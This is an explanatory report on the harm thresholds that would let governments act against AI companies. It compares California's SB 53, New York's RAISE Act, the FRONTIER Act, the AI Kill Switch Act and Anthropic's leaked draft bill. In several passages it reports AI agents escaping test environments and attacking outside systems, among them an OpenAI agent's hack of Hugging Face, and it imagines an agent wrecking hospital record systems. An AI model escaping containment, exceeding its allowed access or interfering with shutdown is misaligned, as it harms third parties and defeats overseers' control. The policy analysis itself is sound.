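# Harm thresholds that trigger government intervention in AI companies

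## What a regulatory trigger is and which ones AI companies face

A regulatory trigger is a stated condition that, once met, requires or allows a government to act against a company, for instance by taking its product off the market. Regulators have applied such conditions to banks, dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors for decades. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face few so far, and lawmakers are still arguing about what these triggers should be.

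The debate intensified in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the draft for apparently treating $999 million of damage and 49 deaths as acceptable.

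The jibe is partly fair, because any numerical threshold leaves some bad outcome just below it, and whoever sets the threshold accepts that outcome. But the draft required only a foreseeable and imminent risk, so its condition could have been met before anyone died. A condition based on predicted harm can work quite differently from one based on actual harm, even if both use the same figures.

### The six parts of a trigger

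Every trigger has six parts, even if its drafters don't state them all. A simple example is the rule that halts trading on US stock exchanges when share prices fall too far in one day.

1. The quantity measured. Here it is the fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, since the previous day's close.
2. The level set. The first halt comes at 7 per cent, if the fall happens before 3.25 in the afternoon. There are further levels at 13 and 20 per cent.
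3. The evidence required. A computer works out the index from the latest trades, second by second, and nobody has to prove anything.
4. The person who decides. There is none, because the rule leaves no choice.
5. The action that follows. All share trading stops.
6. The condition for lifting. After the first halt, fifteen minutes have to pass.

An automatic trigger obliges an authority to act once a threshold is reached. For example, US stock exchanges must halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. On 9 March 2020 the index fell that far within five minutes of the market opening, and trading stopped for 15 minutes.

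A food recall has the same six parts, but nearly all of them are less exact. The US Food and Drug Administration may order a recall when it finds a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or contains an unlabeled allergen, and that it will cause serious illness or death. The quantity is a probability, and the level is "reasonable". The evidence may be laboratory results, reports of illness or an inspector's notes. Officials weigh this evidence, and they must give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily before ordering a recall. They withdraw the order if they find that its grounds don't hold. The trigger is discretionary because the agency may order a recall but doesn't have to.

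AI triggers are much more like the recall than the trading halt. Nobody publishes a running index of how dangerous a model is, so a trigger depends heavily on who supplies the evidence and who judges it. The figures made the headlines in the October dispute, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, spent little time on them. He objected that the outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that a court would decide every question without deferring to them or to the government. Changing either provision could make the trigger fire far more often or hardly at all, even if Congress left the figures alone.

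The condition for lifting an intervention is easy to overlook. If a law lets an official suspend a model but provides no way to reinstate it, the suspension is close to a ban, and an official who knows that may hesitate to suspend the model.

### Four kinds of threshold

News reports use "threshold" for at least four different things, and only one of them lets a government stop anything.

A scope threshold is a size test that decides whom a law covers. Most of these laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Some also test the developer's size. California's law, for example, puts extra duties on developers with substantial annual revenue, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. A company that crosses a scope threshold takes on legal duties, but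 crossing it is not a violation and does not lead officials to take action against the company.

A reporting trigger requires a company to tell the government about certain events, usually called critical safety incidents, which each law lists. The report informs officials but gives them no power to halt the model. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies how to expand the state's list to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, so they cannot reliably direct or stop it. Newsom had in mind several recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. His request suggests that the existing list did not clearly cover them.

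An intervention trigger allows or obliges the government to restrict, suspend or shut down a model. An order that takes effect immediately and is reviewed afterwards is an emergency order. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to intervene during a "loss-of-control scenario", according to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026).

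Finally, a company can set internal thresholds in a safety framework, a document that names the risks it watches for and the point at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The company does the measuring, makes the decision and can rewrite the document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, found a duty to adopt and publish such a framework in all nine. When a law also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, the government can enforce a threshold that the company chose.

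Stanciuc noted that the figures in Anthropic's draft mirror those in California's AI laws. The figures do match, but they serve different purposes. In the state laws that CSIS compared, numbers of this size define catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property loss arising in listed ways from a frontier model. That definition determines which disasters a developer must plan for, so a high number limits the paperwork to the worst cases. Anthropic's draft made the same figures a condition for blocking a model, so a high number limits when the government can intervene. Someone could reasonably support the figures for planning requirements and oppose them as a condition for blocking a model.

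### Damage, capability and behaviour

The three kinds of intervention trigger are based on damage, capability and behaviour. A damage-based trigger fires when deaths, injuries or losses reach a set amount. A capability-based trigger fires when someone shows, or the law presumes, that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done so. A behaviour-based trigger fires on conduct by the model, such as evading control, or by the developer, such as breaking a safety rule, regardless of the damage.

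A capability-based trigger can fire well before a model causes any harm. In a hypothetical case, an outside tester reports on day 1 that a new model, working alone, can break into and take over a copy of a hospital's computer network. The trigger fires that day, although the model is not yet on sale and nobody has been harmed.

Suppose the law has no such trigger, and the developer releases the model on day 30. On day 45 an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) running on the model escapes a test environment at the developer's offices and logs in to a stranger's server. It does no damage there but could have caused serious harm, which makes the event a near miss. Engineers find the traces on day 47, and a behaviour-based trigger aimed at the model fires. If the law also requires a report within three days and the managers don't file one, a behaviour-based trigger aimed at the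 developer fires at the end of day 50.

Suppose that nothing stops the developer at this point either. On day 60, another agent escapes and wrecks the systems of a firm that keeps records for several hundred hospitals. Engineers shut the agent down on day 63. Hospitals turn ambulances away, and some work from paper for weeks. Insurers and coroners begin to count the losses and deaths. On day 150, their count passes the legal threshold and the damage-based trigger fires, 87 days after the agent was shut down.

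The losses may have passed that level on day 61, but the evidence arrived only on day 150. This delay affects the intervention lag, the time from when a trigger condition is met to when the harmful activity stops. A regulator who can see the condition only long afterwards cannot shorten the lag by working faster. By day 150, an order could prevent another such attack, but it could do nothing about the one on the hospitals.

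This case favors the early triggers because the tester on day 1 happened to be right. If the tester had missed the skill, the capability-based trigger would not have fired. And if the model had attacked the hospitals because a criminal told it to, it would not have evaded anyone's control, so a trigger based on evasion would not have fired either. Only the damage-based trigger would have been left. If there had been no attack, a capability-based trigger would have kept a useful product off the market over a danger that never arrived. A damage-based trigger rarely leads to that mistake, because it fires only after someone has been hurt.

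In safety engineering terms, damage is a lagging indicator because it records harm already done, while capability and near misses are leading indicators because they tend to come before harm. *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer for state lawmakers, describes the choice between the two kinds of trigger as one between preventing harm and responding to it. Prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible, but it depends on prediction and may restrict more than it needs to. Responding lets a society learn from what went wrong, but only after people have been harmed. The primer expects a good regime to need some of both, which seems right, but this leaves open which kind of trigger should let regulators shut a model down.

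The middle of the invented case resembles real events. Kuang recounts how, in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. Nobody has reported deaths from these hacks. Each hack would have set off a trigger based on escape from a test environment, but not one set at 50 deaths.

Proposals do not always fit one family. Anthropic's draft sets its level in deaths and dollars, as a damage-based trigger would, but it applies to harm a model is about to cause. That makes it closer to a capability-based trigger, with the added requirement that the harm be imminent. The "loss-of-control scenario" in the AI Kill Switch Act is more plainly behaviour-based, since Rozen reports that the bill defines it as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend.

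### What is law and what is only proposed, December 2026

California has the longest list. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He has since signed two more laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which are licensed to assess a developer's safety measures and report to the government. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

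The same announcement, on 18 November 2026, included the state's recommendations for an emergency shutdown power, which the legislature would have to pass. Newsom said he was ready to call a special session but wanted legislative leaders to agree first, and he had not called one by 26 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027 and has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

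New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to CSIS, Illinois had approved its own bill, Senate Bill 315, by June 2026, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose models accompanies it.

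The US Congress has enacted no law on frontier models. Two House bills date from 23 July 2026: the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose sponsors include Obernolte and Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one member was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Three senators were negotiating a separate bill that month but had not published any text (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's text is a discussion draft.

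In the United States, states have mostly enacted scope thresholds, reporting triggers and duties to publish a safety framework. Nearly all the intervention triggers written for AI are still proposals, but that could change soon. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, and CSIS concluded from the record up to June 2026 that the idea had lost support. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran announced their bill days later, and by November Newsom's administration was recommending a shutdown power.

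A government can also act when no law sets a trigger for AI. On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as CSIS notes. With a stated trigger, the company would have known in advance what could bring on such an order and, depending on the trigger's wording, what could not. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as an attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch that has already targeted it. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so its high threshold would limit the government's power as well as grant it.

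## Damage triggers that count deaths and money

Anthropic took the figures in its draft from California's SB 53, which the legislature passed after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, with no number given, or, for most kinds of event, at least $500 million of damage. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal research site, has a casualty test of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured and a money test of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

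The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 casualties, but the amended version uses the same figures as California. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, which also delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out the amended definition, which follows California's almost word for word. The definitions in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and in the passage of Anthropic's draft quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) do the same.

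The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to count as a "serious incident".

| Text and status in December 2026 | People | Money | Link between model and harm | Harm done or harm risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million of damage | "Caused or materially enabled"; a series of cyberattacks can count together | Mainly risked |
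| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | "Materially contribute"; single incident | Both |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (enforced from January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Both |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, not enacted) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but lost share value does not count | As SB 53 | Both |
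| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, not enacted) | At least 10 dead; no injury test | At least $100 million in "economic damages" | "Causes", by conduct that a developer or operator did not intend | Done |
| Anthropic's draft (discussion text, leaked October 2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, and the risk must be imminent | Risked |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" (enacted June 2024) | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure; "serious harm to property or the environment" | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Done |

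Anthropic's draft sets two alternative triggers: more than 50 victims, or more than $1 billion of damage. Headlines mostly rounded the casualty figure, but an incident with exactly 50 victims falls short. Nothing in the wording allows the two kinds of harm to be added together, so an incident that kills 50 people and destroys $1 billion of property meets neither test.

### Harm done and harm risked

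The damage test in the AI Kill Switch Act covers only harm that has already happened. The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that a listed incident has occurred, and the damage test requires conduct that "causes" the deaths or losses. Even a well-supported prediction of ten deaths would not meet it. Other incidents on the list, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, require no damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident also covers only past harm, but such an incident triggers only reporting.

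Anthropic's draft concerns predicted harm. Novara Media reports that the government would have to show that the risk is imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

SB 53 applies the same figures to possible future harm in its definition of catastrophic risk and to harm already done in its list of critical safety incidents, which includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act copies this approach. Suppose a developer knew that its model might help someone kill thousands of people, and an attacker then used it to kill twelve. Neither text settles whether the catastrophic risk materialised on a small scale or did not materialise because fewer than 51 people died. California avoids this problem for some events by setting a far lower threshold, so a loss of control that causes a single death or bodily injury is a reportable incident.

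A casualty figure in a definition of risk sets how bad a single event would have to be, but not how likely it must be. The definitions require a "material" risk without specifying a probability. If a court treated a 1 per cent chance as material, a model with that chance of causing one event with 60 deaths would qualify, although the expected toll is 0.6 deaths. A model certain to kill 40 people in one event would not qualify. That result is easier to defend in a rule that requires planning than in one that blocks models.

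Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A risk above the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion can therefore be acceptable. The thresholds determine which dangers are included in the comparison. A danger of 30 deaths per incident is excluded, however probable it is.

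### What the count leaves out

Under SB 53, a death counts only if it results from the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. Deaths caused by a gang that uses a model as a hacking tool and supervises it closely would therefore not count. The FRONTIER Act covers some of these cases by adding help with a "cyber weapon", so long as the help is not publicly available. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control.

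The harm must also arise from a "single incident", which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave undefined. A self-spreading program that wrecks a thousand companies overnight is presumably one incident, while ten gangs using the same flaw against the same companies over six weeks presumably cause at least ten. Many real events would fall between these cases, and insurance law suggests how hard they can be to classify. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and his insurers went to court over whether two aircraft hitting two towers counted as one occurrence or two, a difference worth billions of dollars. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence for one group of insurers, and another jury found two for a different group, whose policies were worded differently.

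SB 1047 would have avoided part of this problem because it counted damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act has no single-incident wording, so an official could try to add up separate losses from the same unintended conduct. It is hard to say whether a court would accept the total.

The test for linking a model to the harm is whether it "materially contributed", which is looser than "caused" because a model can contribute to a disaster that had several other causes. If a model supplied one important step in a plot that killed 60 people, all 60 deaths count, and nobody has to work out the model's share. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add that harm from a model combined with other software does not count unless the model materially contributed to it. This seems redundant, though it may help a developer whose model was idle inside someone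 else's product when it failed.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires causation, and the conduct must be "unintended by a developer or operator". The intent requirement is hard to apply to misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, the criminal intends the attack but the developer doesn't. Even if the criminal counts as the operator, the word "or" may mean that the developer's lack of intent is enough to meet the test. A reader could also argue that Congress meant to cover only malfunctions.

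The money test depends heavily on what counts as property. SB 53 defines it only as "tangible or intangible property". A share in a company is intangible property, so on a literal reading a fall in share prices could count as a loss. For a company worth $200 billion, a fall of just over half a per cent on the morning after a hack would pass $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act rules this out by excluding "the loss of value of equity". The exclusion is sensible because share prices fall on rumours and recover within days, so counting those falls would make the threshold easy to cross by accident.

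A threshold based on property damage may not count lost business. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone, mostly in lost revenue and working time. The computers were not destroyed, and a court might well hold that very little property had been damaged. An AI model that caused an identical failure could therefore cost the economy five times the threshold without clearly reaching it. The AI Kill Switch Act's phrase "economic damages" fits such losses much better. It may also cover injuries indirectly, since medical bills and lost wages are economic damages in ordinary US usage. A thousand injured people with average costs of $100,000 would reach $100 million.

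Finally, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude risk from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). The exclusion is meant to hold developers responsible only for the danger their models add, so a developer isn't responsible for a recipe that is also in a library book. Because the source can't be a foundation model, two developers can't each cite the other's product as the public source. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers forty public papers, corrects their errors and turns them into one working procedure. Every fact was public but the procedure wasn't, and a court could decide either way on whether the public papers count as "a substantially similar form".

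All of these rules assume that someone can count the deaths an event caused. That is easy after a bombing but much harder after the attack on hospital records imagined in the previous section, where patients died because ambulances took longer or doctors lacked their notes. Suppose those several hundred hospitals would normally lose 2,000 patients over the same weeks. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 45 in either direction (roughly the square root of 2,000). If the attack killed 60 extra people, the total would be 2,060, which would look like ordinary variation. The attack would meet the casualty test, but the statistics could not show it. Investigators would have to examine individual deaths and argue about whether the attack caused each one. If the threshold were 10 deaths, crossing it would be even harder to detect in such data.

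### Fifty deaths against a billion dollars

No published reason has come to light for setting the thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion. The state laws and federal bills give the figures without explaining them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said only that the company had pulled its threshold "directly from existing standards in California law". The company's framework of June 2026 (Anthropic (2026)) had described the harm as "significant death, injury, or damage", with a footnote recommending a definition in line with SB 53. The numbers were probably a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower thresholds, and industry, which wanted higher ones, as Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

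We can check whether the two halves of the compromise are consistent by putting deaths and dollars on the same scale. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's guidance uses this value, in 2024 prices. The department updates it for inflation and incomes, so a figure in 2026 prices should be somewhat higher.

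At the department's value of $13.7 million per death, 50 deaths come to $685 million, about two-thirds of the $1 billion in the money test. Ten deaths come to $137 million, which is more than the $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act. Reaching the money threshold therefore takes property damage equivalent to 73 deaths under the 50-death rule, and to between seven and eight under the 10-death rule. The two rules imply values of $20 million and $10 million per death, respectively. The department's value lies between them, and an annual update of a few per cent would not change this.

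Injuries make the gap much wider. The department values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 per cent of a life, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries come to about $73 million. They would satisfy the casualty test in SB 53 if a court understood "serious injury", which the law doesn't define, in roughly the same way. The incident described earlier, with 50 dead and exactly $1 billion of property destroyed, satisfies neither test, although it comes to $1.685 billion on the same scale, about 23 times as much.

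The figures could still be right. A legislature may care more about people than about property, and may want a high financial threshold so that a costly software failure that hurts no one doesn't trigger government intervention. But if that was the reasoning, nobody wrote it down, and the AI Kill Switch Act reverses the preference without explanation.

Inflation would also make the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion test easier to meet each year, but not its casualty test. At 3 per cent inflation, $1 billion would buy in ten years what about $744 million buys today. The Act lets officials raise the computing and revenue figures that decide which developers it covers, for reasons that include inflation, but it doesn't let them raise the $1 billion. SB 1047 required the state to adjust its dollar amounts every year.

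### Two tests from autumn 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. The connection with AI was indirect. Organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and rushed patches can break working systems. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

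An outage of this kind wouldn't qualify under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act or the EU's definition, even if it cost well over $1 billion. A model arguably contributed materially, because without it nobody would have found the flaw or rushed out the patch. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control, and finding a flaw for the system's owners is none of these. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't apply because the operator wanted the model to find flaws. The EU's definition covers indirect harm, but a disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and this one was reversible because the aircraft flew again.

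That seems like the right result. A rule broad enough to cover these outages would let a government block a model because it found real security holes, and attackers could still use those holes.

The rise in cyberattacks over the same months is a harder case, because people used AI to do harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of those breaches are thought to involve AI.

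If each of the 830 breaches cost $1.5 million, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $1.245 billion in just over two weeks, in one country. No single-incident rule would count any of these losses, because each breach would be less than a six-hundredth of the threshold. Dropping the single-incident rule would help only a little, because the attackers used different models from different developers and the total does not belong to any one of them. Some of the open models may also be too small to count as frontier models. SB 53's provision for unsupervised cyberattacks would not apply where a human directed the attack. A developer could also argue that its model supplied nothing that wasn't already public, since the British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new.

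A damage trigger that counts only single incidents cannot respond to harm spread across many small ones, even when together they do more damage than the disaster it was written for. An order against one model might be a poor response to such harm, since attackers could switch to another. Officials would still want to know if the total was rising, but such a trigger gives them no reason to track it.

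### The dispute over a floor of 50

Critics of Anthropic's draft objected to having any casualty threshold as much as to how high it was set. Truthdig headlined its article *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported the charge that the proposal lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and turn human life into money.

The draft's thresholds concern anticipated harm, as Tech Times UK also noted, so "free kills" misdescribes them. The phrase would better fit the damage test in the AI Kill Switch Act, because nine people can die without the test being met. But the critics are partly right about the draft. If a model could not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, and could not do more than $1 billion of damage, the draft would give the Commerce Department no ground for seeking a block, even if 40 deaths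 were certain.

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, answers that setting a threshold for one power does not make smaller harms acceptable. Similarly, a law that takes away a driver's licence at 100 miles an hour does not make 95 acceptable, because fines cover the lower speeds. This answer holds only if some other law covers the smaller harms. Cimino said that one does. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, and that the power to block a model would not replace export controls or national security authorities.

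Liability compensates people after they are hurt, and the draft would remove several ways to stop a model before then. It would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. According to Hashim, it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with Cimino's assurance about other tools, though much would depend on the final wording.

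The case for a high floor is that the power to halt a model is itself dangerous. A government could use it to punish a company it dislikes or to extract favours, and even threatening to use it might be enough. Cimino wrote that this power "should be guarded against abuse", and Anthropic's June framework lists several safeguards, including rules that the agency must go to court and may not act on its own assessment of risk. Anthropic had reason to worry, because an export control directive hit two of its models that same month. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but thinks the draft puts the company's business interests first. He would let the government take a model down at once and argue about it in court afterwards, because some frontier AI mistakes cannot be undone.

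The number itself probably gives less protection than its defenders suppose. Officials acting in bad faith can predict 51 deaths as easily as 20, and what stops them is having to prove the prediction to an independent judge. An honest official with good evidence that a model will kill about 30 people has to leave it alone. A high floor on predicted harm therefore restrains honest regulators more reliably than dishonest ones, though it helps a judge somewhat, because a claim of mass death needs more support than a claim of moderate harm. But the June directive came under export control law, with no casualty figure in it. If Cimino is right that export controls would survive the draft, a floor of 50 would not have prevented that directive. If he is wrong, the floor would be the limit of what the federal government could do.

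Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz argues that the politics have changed because lawmakers now have real examples, such as the Hugging Face hack, instead of only hypothetical ones. Yet the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and other critics present as the stronger bill, uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft, 50 casualties and $1 billion. Cutting the draft's casualty threshold to 10 would not address the critics' main complaints, which are about self-certified evaluators and the burden of proof in court.

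## Capability triggers and how dangerous abilities are measured

An official who has to predict 51 deaths first needs evidence of what the model can do. A capability-based trigger relies on that evidence and does not require a prediction of deaths. It has four steps. First, the law identifies which models to test, usually by training compute. Second, testers run a dangerous-capability evaluation, a set of tasks that stand in for harmful ones, such as breaking into a replica of a company's network. Third, somebody compares the results with a stated level. Fourth, if the model has reached that level, either the developer takes on a duty, such as adding safeguards before release, or the government may issue an order.

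A law can require developers to have their models tested without making release depend on the results. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that Congress has not enacted, would forbid a developer to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer joined a federal testing programme. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The developer would also have to give the testers whatever they asked for. The Department of Energy would send the developer a report on the risks, but nothing in the bill would stop a developer that met these requirements from releasing a model that did badly.

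### Compute as a first filter

Training compute is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters in the model (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

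| Text and status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Size test for the heavier duties | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enacted June 2024) | More than 10^25 | None | The European Commission, up or down |
| SB 53, California (in force) | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, not enacted) | More than 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |
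| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, not enacted) | More than 10^26 | None | The Energy Secretary proposes, and Congress must approve |

Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed the same compute threshold as the EU, 10^25 floating-point operations, for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

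The EU also applies its threshold more flexibly than the American texts in the table do. Its law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests comparable abilities. The American texts exclude a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is.

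Lawmakers like to use training compute as a trigger because a developer knows the figure before training ends, an auditor can check it against hardware records, and weak testing can't lower it. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. But two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in capability, depending on their data, their training methods, and the tools and working time they get after training. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine, but not to establish that a model is dangerous.

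Training compute also becomes a worse guide to ability every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. If the gain were threefold, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in just over two years.

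Efficiency may now be improving much faster than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains what doubling the usual rate of progress would mean. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would be 81-fold. If compute still only triples in that fast year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold. An ability that took 10^26 operations would then take less than 4 × 10^24 a year later, which is below even the EU threshold. These figures are illustrative, and at first the new methods would belong to the large companies that the laws already cover. But methods spread when researchers publish or change jobs, and smaller developers could then reach the same ability without coming under the law.

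The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its compute threshold at least every two years and set it where it best covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. Those gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the US House of Representatives' text, oddly, only lets officials raise it. Its sponsors may have wanted to stop an agency from extending the Act to small firms without going back to Congress. The spending test already protects most small firms, though, since a developer that hasn't spent $1 billion in three years doesn't have to publish a safety framework. A cheap, efficient and dangerous model could therefore fall outside the Act's main duties both because it used too little compute and because its developer spent too little.

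### Levels and the tests behind them

The FRONTIER Act leaves the developer of an in-scope model to decide which abilities are dangerous and at what level. The developer must set its own risk thresholds, assess each model against them, and use the results in deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. Company frameworks had already shaped the law by then. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the EU.

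The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. The first covers models that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts able to design new weapons of these kinds. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research.

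No test directly measures whether a model would significantly help a real attacker. Evaluators can ask the model questions that usually only specialists can answer, or compare how well novices plan laboratory work with and without its help. They then have to judge whether a score of, for example, 70 per cent amounts to significant help. Anthropic's policy sets no cut-off score, and the company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine this.

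The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its levels critical capability levels. The company sets an alert threshold below each one, which should give warning before a model reaches that level.

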